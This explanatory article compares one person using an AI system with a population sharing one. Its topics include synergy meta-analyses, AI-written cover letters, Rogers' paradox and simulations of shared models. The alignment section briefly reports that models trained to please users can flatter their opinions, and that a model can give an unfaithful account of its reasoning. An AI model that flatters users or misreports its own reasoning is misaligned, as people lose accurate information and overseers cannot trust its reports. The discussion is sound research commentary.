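# One person with an AI system and many people sharing one: what changes at the level of society

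## How does one person using an AI system differ from a population sharing one?

Human-AI interaction research studies how people work with, learn from and rely on artificial intelligence. Most of its experiments look at a human-AI pair, or dyad, in which one person uses one AI system, usually on a scored task. Such an experiment can show whether a doctor reads scans better with advice from software, or whether a student writes a better essay with a chatbot. Outside the laboratory, hundreds of millions of other people use the same few systems as the doctor and the student, and most of the information those systems provide comes from things that people wrote.

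A shared AI system is one model, or a few similar ones, that many people consult and that often trains on what those people write. Sharing can produce society-level effects, which are changes in a whole population that can't be inferred from the average of its individual interactions. For example, if every driver's navigation app suggests the same side street to avoid a jam, the advice is sensible for each driver, but the side street fills up.

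### How a pair study works

In a typical study of one person working with an AI, participants judge a series of cases, such as whether a hotel review is fake or which bird is in a photograph. The researchers then compare the scores of the person alone, the AI alone, and the person who sees the AI's answer before giving a final one. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that produced very different results on two of its tasks, even though the study design, interface, participant pool and AI accuracy were the same.

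| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Both together | Both, against the person alone | Both, against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The last two columns correspond to the two main measures in this literature, augmentation and synergy. Augmentation means that the pair beats the person alone. Synergy means that the pair beats both the person alone and the AI alone. On hotel reviews there was augmentation without synergy. The AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but the AI alone was more accurate than the pair. On birds there was both. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who know more than the AI about a subject are also better at telling when to overrule it.

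Studies score performance in different units, so a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) needs a common scale. The usual one here is Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (average score of the pair − average score of the baseline) ÷ standard deviation of the scores,

with a small correction for small samples. A *g* of 0.5 puts the pair's average half a standard deviation above the baseline, and a negative *g* puts it below. For augmentation the baseline is the person alone. For synergy it is whichever of the two did better alone.

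### What the pair studies found

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified, containing 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. On average, the pair scored well above the person alone (*g* = 0.64) but somewhat below the better of the two (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On the measures the researchers chose, giving the task to whichever was better alone would therefore have worked better on average.

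Results varied widely around these averages. The pair beat both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two (*g* = 0.46), but fell well short of the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Tasks where people chose from fixed options showed losses. Tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, leaned towards gains, but that result rests on only 34 effect sizes and was not clearly different from zero. In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision.

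The figure for augmentation may be somewhat too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies showing a benefit over the person alone were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for synergy. The age of the sample is probably a bigger problem, because it ends in mid-2023 and so includes no tests of the systems people use now. If pairs do perform worse than the AI alone when the AI is better than the person, a new sample with much stronger AI might well show larger losses on the same kinds of task, unless people have become better at knowing when to defer.

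In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) examined whether people could get better at working with AI. They went back to all 74 papers and coded whether each experiment gave participants a chance to learn. Most did not. The studies typically consisted of one session with no practice round, and the median number of cases was 30. Only 10 of the 74 studies (14%) included a condition in which participants found out which of their answers were right. Without that feedback, people have little basis for deciding when to trust the AI.

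Synergy was higher in the studies with feedback (*g* = 0.12) than in those without (*g* = −0.17), but neither average differed clearly from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them was weak, favouring one by a little over two to one. The contrast was larger in studies where the AI also explained its answers, with a *g* of 0.30 when participants got feedback and −0.31 when they didn't. This is plausible, since an explanation is only useful to someone who can learn whether to believe it. But the 0.30 figure rests on 24 effect sizes, and no study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways too. Berger and colleagues adjusted for the features coded in the original meta-analysis, one at a time, and the direction of the result held. They call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

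Those experiments would be valuable, but they would only study one person with one AI system. A participant might learn, over the course of 200 cases, when to overrule that system, and the experiment would end before she told a colleague or posted her answers where a later model would train on them.

### The network around the pair

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) explicitly contrasts a population sharing an AI system with the "dyadic" case of one person using one. Earlier work focused on how to make a single interaction go well, whereas this paper models a network in which many humans learn from one AI system while it learns from all of them. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (Cui and Yasseri, 2024) had already applied the terms of network science to mixed groups of people and machines. Each person or AI is a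 node, each relationship between them is a link, and the whole network can have properties that none of its members has.

The network is easy enough to draw in words. Put the world at the bottom of the page, a crowd of people in the middle and the AI at the top. One set of arrows runs from the world to the people, who try things and see what happens. Another runs between the people, who ask, watch and read each other. A third runs from the AI down to everyone who consults it. The last runs from the people back up to the AI, which trains on what they write and on how they rate its answers. (Some systems now have an arrow of their own from the world, because they run code or carry out tasks and see the result, and Collins and colleagues allow for that as well.)

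A pair study observes only one of these arrows, from the AI to a single person. If it gives outcome feedback, it also includes a small part of the arrow from the world, but the experimenter supplies the right answer, which somebody would have to find in ordinary life. It leaves out the arrows between people and the arrow from people to the AI. In the usual design, the AI's accuracy stays the same throughout the study, regardless of how much the participants know.

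Four terms describe what goes on along these arrows, and none of them needs a computer to explain it.

Individual learning means finding something out for oneself, which takes time or effort, as when a woman starts a new job and times three routes to the office. She may get it wrong, for example if she tried the best route on a bad day. A colleague who asks her which way to drive is using social learning, which means adopting information that another person or an AI system already has. This is quicker and easier, and usually sensible, but it lags behind current conditions because somebody had to time the routes first. If roadworks began this morning, the colleague has copied last week's best route. Asking a chatbot for the route would also be social learning, insofar as its answer derives from people who once drove it.

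Now suppose the woman pins her timings to the office noticeboard. Forty people save ten minutes a day, and none of them pays her for it. Their saved time is an externality, which is a cost or benefit to others that the person making a choice does not take into account. She timed the routes for her own sake, without thinking of the forty. Car exhaust is the standard harmful example, since other people breathe the fumes from the driver's journey. A pair study measures only the person taking part, so its results cannot include externalities, good or bad.

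An equilibrium is a state in which nobody can gain by switching strategy alone, so the mix of strategies stays stable. Shoppers at two supermarket tills reach one within minutes by joining the shorter queue until the queues are about equal. An equilibrium can also leave everyone worse off. When the front rows stand up at a concert, everyone behind has to stand too. Nobody can then see better by sitting down alone, but everyone is more tired and has much the same view as before. The idea matters for AI because people choose how much to find out for themselves and how much to ask, and the better choice for each depends on what the rest are doing. A one-session experiment measures people's first response to a tool, which may be far from the equilibrium they reach after adjusting to the tool and to one another.

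### How people's writing and ratings reach the model

People's influence on the AI is the least familiar of these influences. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is first trained on an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Training splits the text into words and pieces of words and adjusts the model until it predicts the next piece well. To do that across millions of documents, the model has to learn much of their content. People then score or compare the model's answers, and a further round of training, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, makes the kinds of answer they preferred more likely.

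Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, write that tens of thousands of people supply such ratings and describe them as employees, so this influence on the model comes from a hired group much smaller than the public. Ordinary users contribute mostly by publishing. For example, someone asks a chatbot how to fix a leaking tap, corrects the answer after trying the repair and posts the corrected version on a forum, and the next model may train on the post. Builders can also update a model using its conversations with users and the preferences users express in them, a possibility raised by Collins and colleagues, who add that not every conversation would be worth including.

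Farrell and colleagues illustrate the result with a cover letter. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is in effect dealing, through the chatbot, with thousands of earlier applicants, the writers of millions of other letters, and the raters. They also argue that large models are not intelligent agents at all, which is a much more contentious claim. The network picture does not depend on that claim, because a very capable agent that had learned from everyone and advised everyone would have the same position in the network.

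Developers update a model with this material only at intervals, because each update is costly. Between updates, the model's training reflects the world as people had described it by the last update. Web search fills part of the gap, mostly with pages that other people had to write. Collins and colleagues use snow in Boston to show that some gaps matter more than others. Snow in January adds nothing new, while snow in June would be a reason to update the model. The importance of a gap also depends on the subject, so a model that is a year out of date will do well on Roman history but badly on this week's train strikes.

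### How many people share how few systems

In November 2026 Adam Fry, who heads consumer products at OpenAI, said that 1.2 billion people use the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, each week, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). That would be about one person in seven worldwide, but the true number is probably lower because someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. OpenAI has acknowledged this problem in its own research, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion users in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026), but that count is monthly and includes people who open the app once and don't return. The two figures can't be added to get a total because many people use both.

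Estimates of how concentrated this use is vary widely. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reported an estimate by the research firm Graphite that ChatGPT accounted for more than 81% of the 76 billion web and app sessions six chatbots had in September 2026. Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) put ChatGPT below half of the market in June, with Gemini gaining. Heavy users count for more in a share of sessions than in a share of users, and the result also depends on which competitors are included, so no single percentage is enough to establish how dominant one provider is. Even on the lower estimate, ChatGPT had more than a billion users a month.

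## When do findings about single users hold for a whole society?

Suppose a trial finds that doctors read 80% of scans correctly on their own and 85% with advice from software. A health service with 1,000 doctors would like to conclude that if all of them get the software, it can expect 50 more correct readings in every 1,000 scans and otherwise carry on as before. The result carries over in this simple way only if four conditions hold, on top of the usual requirement that the doctors in the trial resemble the rest:

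- One person's use of the AI does not affect other people's results. This is roughly true of scans, since a correct reading for one patient takes nothing from the next (at least until the extra tumours fill the surgeons' lists). It is false wherever people compete, and then some of what users gain is what others lose.
- People's errors are independent. If they aren't, the average may still be 85%, but a second opinion from a colleague with the same software is worth much less, and a tumour that the software can't recognise may get past all 1,000 doctors in the same month.
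- The AI does not change in response to its users. If the next version trains on reports that doctors wrote with help from the current one, the trial measured a system that will soon be gone, and its successor could be better or worse.
- People keep producing the knowledge that the AI draws on. Somebody has to find out what a shadow on a scan turned out to be. If doctors follow up fewer cases because the software seems to know already, accuracy may hold up well until the disease or the scanner changes, and then there is little new to train on.

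Changes in the AI and in the supply of knowledge take months or years to appear, so a longer trial might detect them. Effects of one person's use on other people, including those who don't use the AI, are harder to detect. Statisticians call these effects interference. They can be present from the first day, and a trial of any length can miss them because they affect both the people with the AI and the people without it.

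### Own use and everyone else's use

Y(own use, share of others using) denotes a person's average outcome. Own use is 1 for someone with the AI and 0 for someone without it. The share runs from 0, when nobody else uses the AI, to 1, when everybody else does.

A pair experiment gives the AI to some participants and withholds it from others, while the world outside carries on with today's share of users, *p*. It therefore estimates

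Y(1, *p*) − Y(0, *p*).

A society deciding whether it is better off with the AI needs to compare a world where everyone uses it with a world where nobody does:

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0).

If other people's use makes no difference, the second number in the brackets is irrelevant and the two quantities are equal. Otherwise they can be far apart, and it helps to split the society-level effect in two:

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] + [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)].

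The first bracket is what a person gains by using the AI when everyone else already does. The second is what happens to a non-user when everyone else starts using it. A pair experiment gives no information about the second bracket, and it measures the first only if the gain is the same at today's share of users as it would be if everyone used the AI.

For example, 100 equally good applicants for 10 places each have a 10% chance. An application polished by an AI is always twice as likely to succeed as a plain one, but the number of places stays at 10.

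| Applicants using the AI | Chance for a user | Chance for a non-user | Gap that a pair experiment would find | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10% | – | 10% |
| 1 | 19.8% | 9.9% | +9.9 points | 10% |
| 25 | 16% | 8% | +8 points | 10% |
| 50 | 13.3% | 6.7% | +6.7 points | 10% |
| 99 | 10.1% | 5.0% | +5.0 points | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | – | – | 10% |

The lone user almost doubles his chance. An experiment at any stage of adoption would find, correctly, that the AI helps the person who uses it. But when all 100 use it, everyone's chance is back at 10%, so the society-level effect is zero. In terms of the two brackets, using the AI raises a person's chance by 5 percentage points when everyone else uses it, which only offsets the 5 points a non-user loses when everyone else adopts it.

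Once every applicant uses the AI, no one gains by giving it up alone, because their chance of getting a place would drop from 10% to 5%. If it costs $20 a month, the 100 applicants together pay $2,000 a month to compete for the same ten places. They may still be glad to have it if it saves each of them an evening of writing, because one applicant's saved time doesn't reduce another's.

A fixed number of places is an extreme case. Interference can also be positive. If one person looks something up and tells the whole office, a pair experiment understates the benefit. The example also assumes that all applicants are equally good. When they aren't, applications help employers choose between them, and if everyone polishes their application, the number of places stays the same but who gets them may change.

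### What happened to cover letters

Galdin and Silbert (*Making Talk Cheap*, 2025) studied this on Freelancer.com, a large marketplace for short online jobs, where workers apply with a price and a brief letter. Their data cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. Galdin said in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers there receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so they value anything that helps them tell good workers from bad.

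Cover letters used to help employers identify good workers through what economists call signalling. A signal is informative if it takes effort and good workers find that effort more worthwhile than bad ones do. Workers spent only about a minute and a half on average reading the job post and writing the letter. But those who took longer wrote letters that fitted the job better, and once hired, they more often finished the job with a five-star rating.

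Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade the letters on nine criteria, such as whether the writer had clearly read the job post, and combined the grades into a score from 0 to 18. Letters from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 averaged 5.2, while letters that workers produced in 2024 with the platform's own AI tool averaged 11.9. Among the AI-assisted letters, the link between effort and score was reversed. Letters that took longer scored lower, so a good letter was no longer a sign of effort.

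| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as a better letter | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Jobs filled, relative to before | 1 | 0.97 |
| Success rate per application, relative to before | 1 | 0.45 |

(A "better letter" here scores one standard deviation higher, and the later figure for it comes from jobs posted after 26 March 2024.)

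The lower rows look much like the example with ten places. Employers filled almost the same share of jobs as before, but applications per job more than doubled, so the success rate of each application fell roughly in proportion. It is unclear how much of the increase in applications was due to AI, because a before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of other changes, such as an influx of workers who had never won a job on the platform.

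Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, come closer to separating the effect on users from the effect on the market. Freelancer.com launched its letter-writing tool in April 2023, without advance notice and only for workers on certain membership plans. Employers couldn't see who had used it. Using 2.4 million applications from 18,248 workers, Cui and colleagues compared how results changed after the launch for workers with and without access. Access made letters more tailored to the job by 0.16 standard deviations on average, though many workers with access rarely used the tool. It also raised the chance that an employer would get in touch by 5.2%, but this result is fragile, and they describe it as suggestive.

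This result is mildly encouraging, but it comes from the equivalent of a pair experiment. Cui and colleagues point out that it leaves out anything that affected both groups alike. They write a worker's outcome as depending on the worker's own access and on the state of the market, much like the notation above, and then study the market separately in a larger sample of 5.8 million applications. After the launch, a given improvement in tailoring brought 52% fewer extra replies from employers than before. The fall was 70% for letters written with the tool and 36% for letters written without it. Workers who never used the tool and kept writing careful letters themselves therefore lost part of the reward for doing so. Some of the letters counted as written without the tool may have come from ChatGPT, which the platform couldn't detect, so the figure for letters written without any AI is uncertain.

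Employers instead relied more on workers' track records, and the link between those records and replies grew 22% stronger. This is sensible, but it favours established workers over newcomers. Neither the share of jobs filled nor average pay changed. So if the tool helped some workers get jobs, it probably did so at the expense of others.

To estimate what would happen if letters lost their value, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market using pre-ChatGPT data, then removed the letters. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, but the total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1%, so most of the change was in who got the work. Hiring shifted this way because everything else an employer can see about a worker, including reputation, explains only about 3% of the differences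 in ability, and because abler workers tend to have higher costs and so lose out when workers compete only on price.

The 19% and 14% figures come from a simulation in which the letters lose all their value. In mid-2024 the letters still had more than half their old value, so the actual effects up to then were presumably smaller. The harm could well be greater in a market where employers can't rely on reviews instead, such as the market for first jobs.

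Experiments in other settings found similar results. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. In experiments by Cowgill and colleagues with job candidates and entrepreneurs, AI made evaluators 4–9% less able to tell the skilled from the less qualified, according to Columbia Business School. A study that gave people a chatbot and graded their letters would have found a clear benefit in all of these settings.

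### A bot that gave nothing

A pair study can also err in the other direction, leading researchers to reject a machine that helps a group. Shirado, Hou and Jung (2023), in *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks*, arranged people in lines of five for a sharing game. In each of ten rounds, every player received 30 units and decided how much to give each neighbour in the line. The units were worth money only to the neighbour who received them, so players earned only what their neighbours gave them. The study included 496 people in 120 networks.

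The strongest positions in the line are second and fourth, although the middle looks better. Each end player can trade only with their neighbor and so depends on that neighbor, who can also trade with the middle player. In all-human games, players in the second and fourth positions finished with an average satisfaction of 1.62 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −0.43 for players at the ends.

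In some games a bot took one of the places. A reciprocal bot gave away all its units, dividing them according to what each neighbour had given it, while a stingy bot gave nothing. For any one person, the stingy bot is as bad a partner as the rules allow, but in the middle of the line it raised the human players' average satisfaction from 0.59 to 1.10. The bot's neighbours soon stopped giving to it, which split the line into two pairs whose members had every reason to trade fully with each other. Satisfaction rose from −0.43 to 1.36 at the ends of the line and fell from 1.62 to 0.81 in second and fourth place. The players earned slightly less on average (207 units against 223), but the difference could have been due to chance.

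The same bot did harm one place further along, in second place. There it left the player at the end with no partner, and average satisfaction fell from 0.35 to −0.16. (The comparison figures differ because each leaves out the position the bot took.) The generous bot achieved little in the middle, where people responded by letting more of their own units go to waste. It did raise satisfaction in second place, which the researchers hadn't predicted.

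The two main results for the stingy bot are only just significant by the usual test (p = 0.044 and 0.049, one-sided), with 15 to 19 networks in each condition. The researchers had registered both predictions in advance, which makes the results more credible. The bots also followed fixed rules in a tiny network, which is very different from a chatbot with a billion users. The experiment is still quite convincing as a demonstration that a machine's value to a group can have the opposite sign from its value to the person dealing with it. Shirado and colleagues present it as evidence against a "dyadic economic view" of human-AI interaction, but they don't recommend stingy machines in general, because a misplaced one makes things worse.

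### Can an AI serve every user well and still harm the group?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions or values. Aligning AI systems with single users might not produce good results for a population, even if each user benefits. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that well-aligned systems can still form a harmful collective through competition and feedback. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) similarly argues that an individual can meet its specification perfectly and still take part in harmful collective dynamics.

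One objection is that an AI which helps its user by hurting other people was never well aligned. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) treat alignment as a relationship between the AI, the user, the developer and society. They call an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours any of the first three at society's expense, including when it benefits the user but harms everyone else. By that standard, an assistant that makes cover letters useless for all applicants while pleasing each of them could count as misaligned, and there would then be no gap between alignment and social benefit.

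This objection works well against some examples. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes experiments in which an assistant helping one user sharply reduced a bystander's control over their surroundings, even when it could have taken actions that benefited both. An assistant with a better goal would have chosen those actions. But taking third parties into account is hard in practice. The same paper tested giving equal weight to the user and the bystander, and it notes that with many bystanders the assistant would need an unrealistic amount of knowledge about what each can do. Gabriel and colleagues themselves accept that it isn't clear how an assistant should balance one person's benefit against another's harm, or whether it should always try, since people expect an assistant to be somewhat on their side.

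*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, some of them members of the research group EuroSafeAI, offers a stronger reply. They argue that some harms appear only in the aggregate and can come from systems that are helpful, harmless and within the rules in every conversation. In their hypothetical example, a government agency invites public comments on a proposed rule and checks everyone's identity so that nobody can comment twice. Officials have always taken long, well-argued comments as a sign that people know and care about an issue. If most people now have an AI write their comments, those features no longer show effort or knowledge, and the agency misjudges what the public wants, even though no comment is fraudulent and no chatbot has misbehaved. The example has the same structure as the case that Galdin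 and Silbert measured, with officials in place of employers.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues don't claim that alignment is irrelevant. They sort the risks into three kinds:

- Some come from cost and scale, such as agencies drowning in acceptable submissions, and would persist however well aligned the models were.
- Some are side effects of alignment methods themselves. Training a model to satisfy its users can make it flatter their opinions, for example.
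- Some come from flaws that better alignment could fix, such as a model giving an unfaithful account of its own reasoning.

Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. If it includes having no disproportionate ill effects on society, then Gabriel and colleagues are right by definition. But on that definition, nobody can establish that a system is aligned by examining its answers one at a time. Großmann adds that if any bad outcome counts as proof of misalignment, the term becomes an untestable catch-all for failure. Gabriel and colleagues would probably accept much of this, since they also call for evaluation at the level of society and say that existing methods focus too narrowly on the model.

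The 100 applicants show why case-by-case care isn't enough, since refusal isn't clearly right for any single request. When the first applicant asks for help, the assistant can raise his chance by almost 10 points while lowering the chance of each of the other 99 by about a tenth of a point. Those losses add up to exactly what he gains, but each is too small for anyone to notice. Once 99 people are using the AI, refusing the hundredth would leave her with half the chance of everyone else and do almost nothing to restore the value of a letter.

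The developer of a shared AI system can set a rule for all requests, which no human letter-writer could do. For example, it could have its chatbot help people edit public comments but not write them from scratch. However, as long as other chatbots are available, a developer that did this alone would mostly send its users to a competitor.

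## Does cheap learning from a shared AI make a population better informed?

A model from 1988 gives a reason to doubt that a shared AI system giving everyone quick, free answers would leave a population better informed. In that model, people copy each other's knowledge because it benefits them, and more and more of them do so until nobody is better off than if copying had never existed. This may be surprising, because people don't compete for facts as they do for jobs, and one person can learn a fact without taking it from anybody else.

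### Rogers' paradox

A common assumption was that if natural selection produced the human capacity for culture (whatever people learn from each other), this capacity must on average help those who have it. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), the anthropologist Alan Rogers tested the assumption on an imaginary animal, the snerdwump.

Snerdwumps live in a changing environment and can learn how to behave in two ways. Some learn individually, like rats that try unfamiliar foods and occasionally poison themselves. Others copy a member of the previous generation. The argument goes as follows:

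1. An individual learner does equally well whatever the others do, since she gets her information straight from the world and pays the full cost herself.
2. When copiers are rare, nearly everyone they copy is a learner. Their information is only one generation old and costs them little, so they do better than learners as long as the world changes slowly.
3. When everyone copies, nobody is watching the world. The information in circulation gets older every generation until it is worthless, and copiers do worse than a learner would.
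4. Somewhere in between, copiers and learners do equally well. Copying spreads up to that point and no further.

At that point learners get what they always got, and copiers get the same, so the average is no different from what it was before anyone copied. The precise numbers don't matter, as long as copiers do worse as they become more common.

Researchers call this Rogers' paradox because culture has clearly benefited humans a great deal. Rogers agreed, and concluded that the benefit must come from something missing from the model.

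### The paradox in numbers

Suppose the right answer is worth 1. Learners always find it but lose *c* = 0.3 in doing so, which leaves them with 0.70. Copiers lose nothing. They take their answer from a random person in the previous round, and they are right if that person was right and the world hasn't changed since. The chance of a change, *u*, is 0.05 per round.

If *h* is the share of learners and *q* the share of people who are right, then once things have settled down

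*q* = *h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *u*)*q*, which gives *q* = *h* ÷ [1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *u*)].

A copier earns (1 − *u*)*q* on average, and the average over the whole population is *q* − *ch*.

| Learners | People who are right | Learner's payoff | Copier's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.70 | 0.95 (for the first to copy) | 0.70 |
| 75% | 98% | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 95% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
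| 38% | 92% | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 20% | 83% | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 12% | 74% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 51% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The first person to copy earns 0.95 instead of 0.70 and does almost no harm. As others follow, the population saves a lot of effort and loses little accuracy, so the average rises. The average peaks at about 0.81, when 38% of people still learn for themselves, and copying would clearly benefit the population if it spread no further.

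But at that point a learner who gives up learning can still go from 0.70 to 0.88. She has no reason to consider how her learning benefited the people who copied her, directly or at second hand. In a population of 1,000 with 200 learners left, the next learner to give up gains about 0.09, while the other 999 people lose about 0.66 in total. Giving up stops being worthwhile only when learners are down to about 12% of the population, and by then everyone is back at 0.70.

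Easy copying also makes this population worse informed. When everyone learned for themselves, everyone was right, and now only 74% are. People are no worse off overall, because most of them no longer spend the 0.3 in effort that learning takes, and this saving exactly offsets the loss in accuracy.

The share of learners at equilibrium is *u*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*c*(1 − *u*)], which matches Rogers' formula when copying is free. If the world changes at 1% per round, 2.4% of people keep learning; at 20%, 58% do. Fewer people need to learn in a more stable world, but individual choices cancel the whole benefit, so the payoff is 0.70 in both cases.

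These effects take time to appear. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) simulated a version in which people can ask an AI model trained on what people write, with the same cost and rate of change as here. After the model arrived, the average payoff first rose, because most people were still learning and the model was accurate, then fell back to 0.70 as reliance spread. Anyone who surveyed this population early on would have correctly reported that the AI was making people better off.

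According to *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game*, Boyd and Richerson, two theorists of cultural evolution, pointed out that there is no paradox here if copying only saves people the effort of learning for themselves. They found that copying can leave a population better off when it also makes people's own learning easier or more effective. That condition matters for AI, which could plausibly help or hinder people's own learning.

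### Adding an AI that learns from everyone

Collins and colleagues added an AI to a simulation of this kind, with 1,000 agents representing people. At any time there is one right way to behave, and at each step there is a 1% chance that it changes. Agents who behave the right way have a 93% chance of surviving to the next step, and the others have an 85% chance. New agents replace the dead and nearly always inherit a survivor's way of learning, so ways of learning that work better spread.

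Individual learning is less reliable here than in the worked example, succeeding 66% of the time. The simulation applies the 5% penalty for learning to the chance of success, reducing it to 0.95 × 0.66 = 0.627. Copying a random agent carries no penalty. The outcome is the share of agents who behave the right way, averaged over the last 50,000 of 200,000 steps. Because the penalty lowers this share directly, the share reflects effort as well as knowledge. It was about 0.58 both with individual learning only (0.627 multiplied by the survival rate of 0.93) and with copying allowed.

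Collins and colleagues then added an AI that anyone can consult for free. After every step it adjusts to match the whole population, so that if 58% of people are right, it gives the right answer 58% of the time. The result was still about 0.58, even when they made the AI cheaper or more reliable relative to copying from another person.

This makes sense, because asking such an AI is just a convenient way of copying a random person. In Rogers' model the final payoff depends on what it costs to find things out, whereas an AI of this type only lowers the cost of copying. (The result rests on the simulations. The formulas that Collins and colleagues print for people copying people don't reproduce it, because with the paper's own numbers they make copying worse than learning at every mix, and then nobody would have a reason to copy.)

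### Which safeguards help the population?

Collins and colleagues went on to vary how people use the AI, how the AI learns, and what using it does to people.

| Change to the simulation | For the person using the AI | For the population |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the AI when it is worse than learning alone | Protects against bad advice | No change |
| Let people override an answer that fails | Better results | Better, though less so if the world changes very fast |
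| Update the AI more often | Fresher answers | Better up to a point, then little change |
| Let the AI learn from the world itself | Depends on how well it learns | Much better if it learns cheaply and well, worse if it learns badly and nobody checks |
| Each use weakens the person's own learning | Lower ability to find out alone | Worse, unless people can turn to each other instead |

Withholding the AI helps individuals but not the population. Collins and colleagues made the AI unavailable whenever a person could expect to do better by learning alone. People relied on it much less, but the population was no better informed than before.

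The worked example shows why. The rule would switch the AI off once fewer than 12% of people were learning for themselves. But people stop moving to the AI at that point anyway, so the whole gain has gone by the time the rule has any effect. To keep the average at 0.81, the rule would have to switch the AI off at 38%, when every user would still do better with it than without it. No user would want that for herself, and it would count as a mistake in a pair study.

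### Checking the answer

A person who uses overriding takes the AI's answer, sees whether it works, and finds out for herself if it doesn't. *Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) proposed this strategy as a solution to the original paradox and showed that it always beats pure copying and typically beats pure individual learning. Once common, it also does at least as well as the alternatives unless copying is very inaccurate, the world changes very fast, or copying takes much more effort than individual learning.

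A critical learner fails only if both methods fail, so her chance of ending up right is

1 − (1 − chance that the copied answer is right) × (1 − chance of finding out alone).

If the AI is right 58% of the time and a person has a 62.7% chance of finding the right answer alone, the share of people who end up right is 1 − 0.42 × 0.373, or about 84%. The AI then learns from that population, so its next answers are better, and the gains build on each other.

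In the worked example, suppose everyone checks the AI's answers and checking doesn't reduce their payoff. Everybody ends up right, and people lose the 0.3 for learning on their own only in the 5% of cases where the AI's answer is out of date. The average payoff is 1 − 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.985, well above even the best mix of learners and copiers. It is higher because critical learners investigate the stale answers, which everyone else needs someone to do, while pure learners spend most of their effort rediscovering things that haven't changed. Le subtracted 0.05 per check and still got an average of 0.93, although whether people keep checking depends on how much each check reduces their payoff.

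Whether a shared AI makes a population better informed depends on whether people can tell when its answers are wrong. *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved* (Rendell, Fogarty and Laland, 2009) explicitly assumes that individuals can know that a copied behaviour doesn't fit the world without knowing what would. That is reasonable for a leaking tap, which goes on leaking if the advice was bad, and for a computer program that crashes. It is much less reasonable for a medical diagnosis or a date in a history essay, where a wrong answer looks the same as a right one. Someone who asks which pension to choose may have to wait thirty years to find out whether the advice was good.

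Collins and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes accept a model's output as correct when it isn't. They also cite Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires that users be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output. People in the simulation have that power and always know when to use it, but a law can't give people that knowledge.

Rendell and colleagues also tested how far the result depends on who copies whom, by placing 6,400 individuals on a grid and comparing copying from neighbours with copying from anyone. With neighbours, copying could spread even while it pushed the average below that of individual learners, which is worse than Rogers' result. In other conditions, plain copying raised the average. Critical learning usually solved the problem, as did trying first and copying only after failing, but in some conditions plain copying displaced both.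 A single AI that draws on everybody is more like copying from anyone, so Rogers' original paradox is probably a better guide to it than the worse result from copying neighbours.

### Updating the AI, and letting it find things out

Simulations by Collins and colleagues suggest that developers can save money by leaving gaps between updates, as long as the gaps are short relative to how fast the world changes. In a population of critical learners, updates beyond a certain frequency made almost no difference. The population did worse when updates were less frequent than that, especially in a fast-changing world.

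If 5% of answers go out of date each step, an answer that was right at the last update has a 95% chance of still being right after one step, 77% after five and 60% after ten. If only 1% go out of date each step, the chance after ten steps is 90%.

More frequent updates still only give the AI knowledge that people already have. In another experiment, Collins and colleagues let the AI learn directly from the world, as systems do when they run a program to see whether it works. When this took few resources and usually succeeded, the population's knowledge improved substantially, whether or not people checked the AI's answers. The paradox depends on people doing the work of acquiring every new piece of knowledge, and here the AI did some of it.

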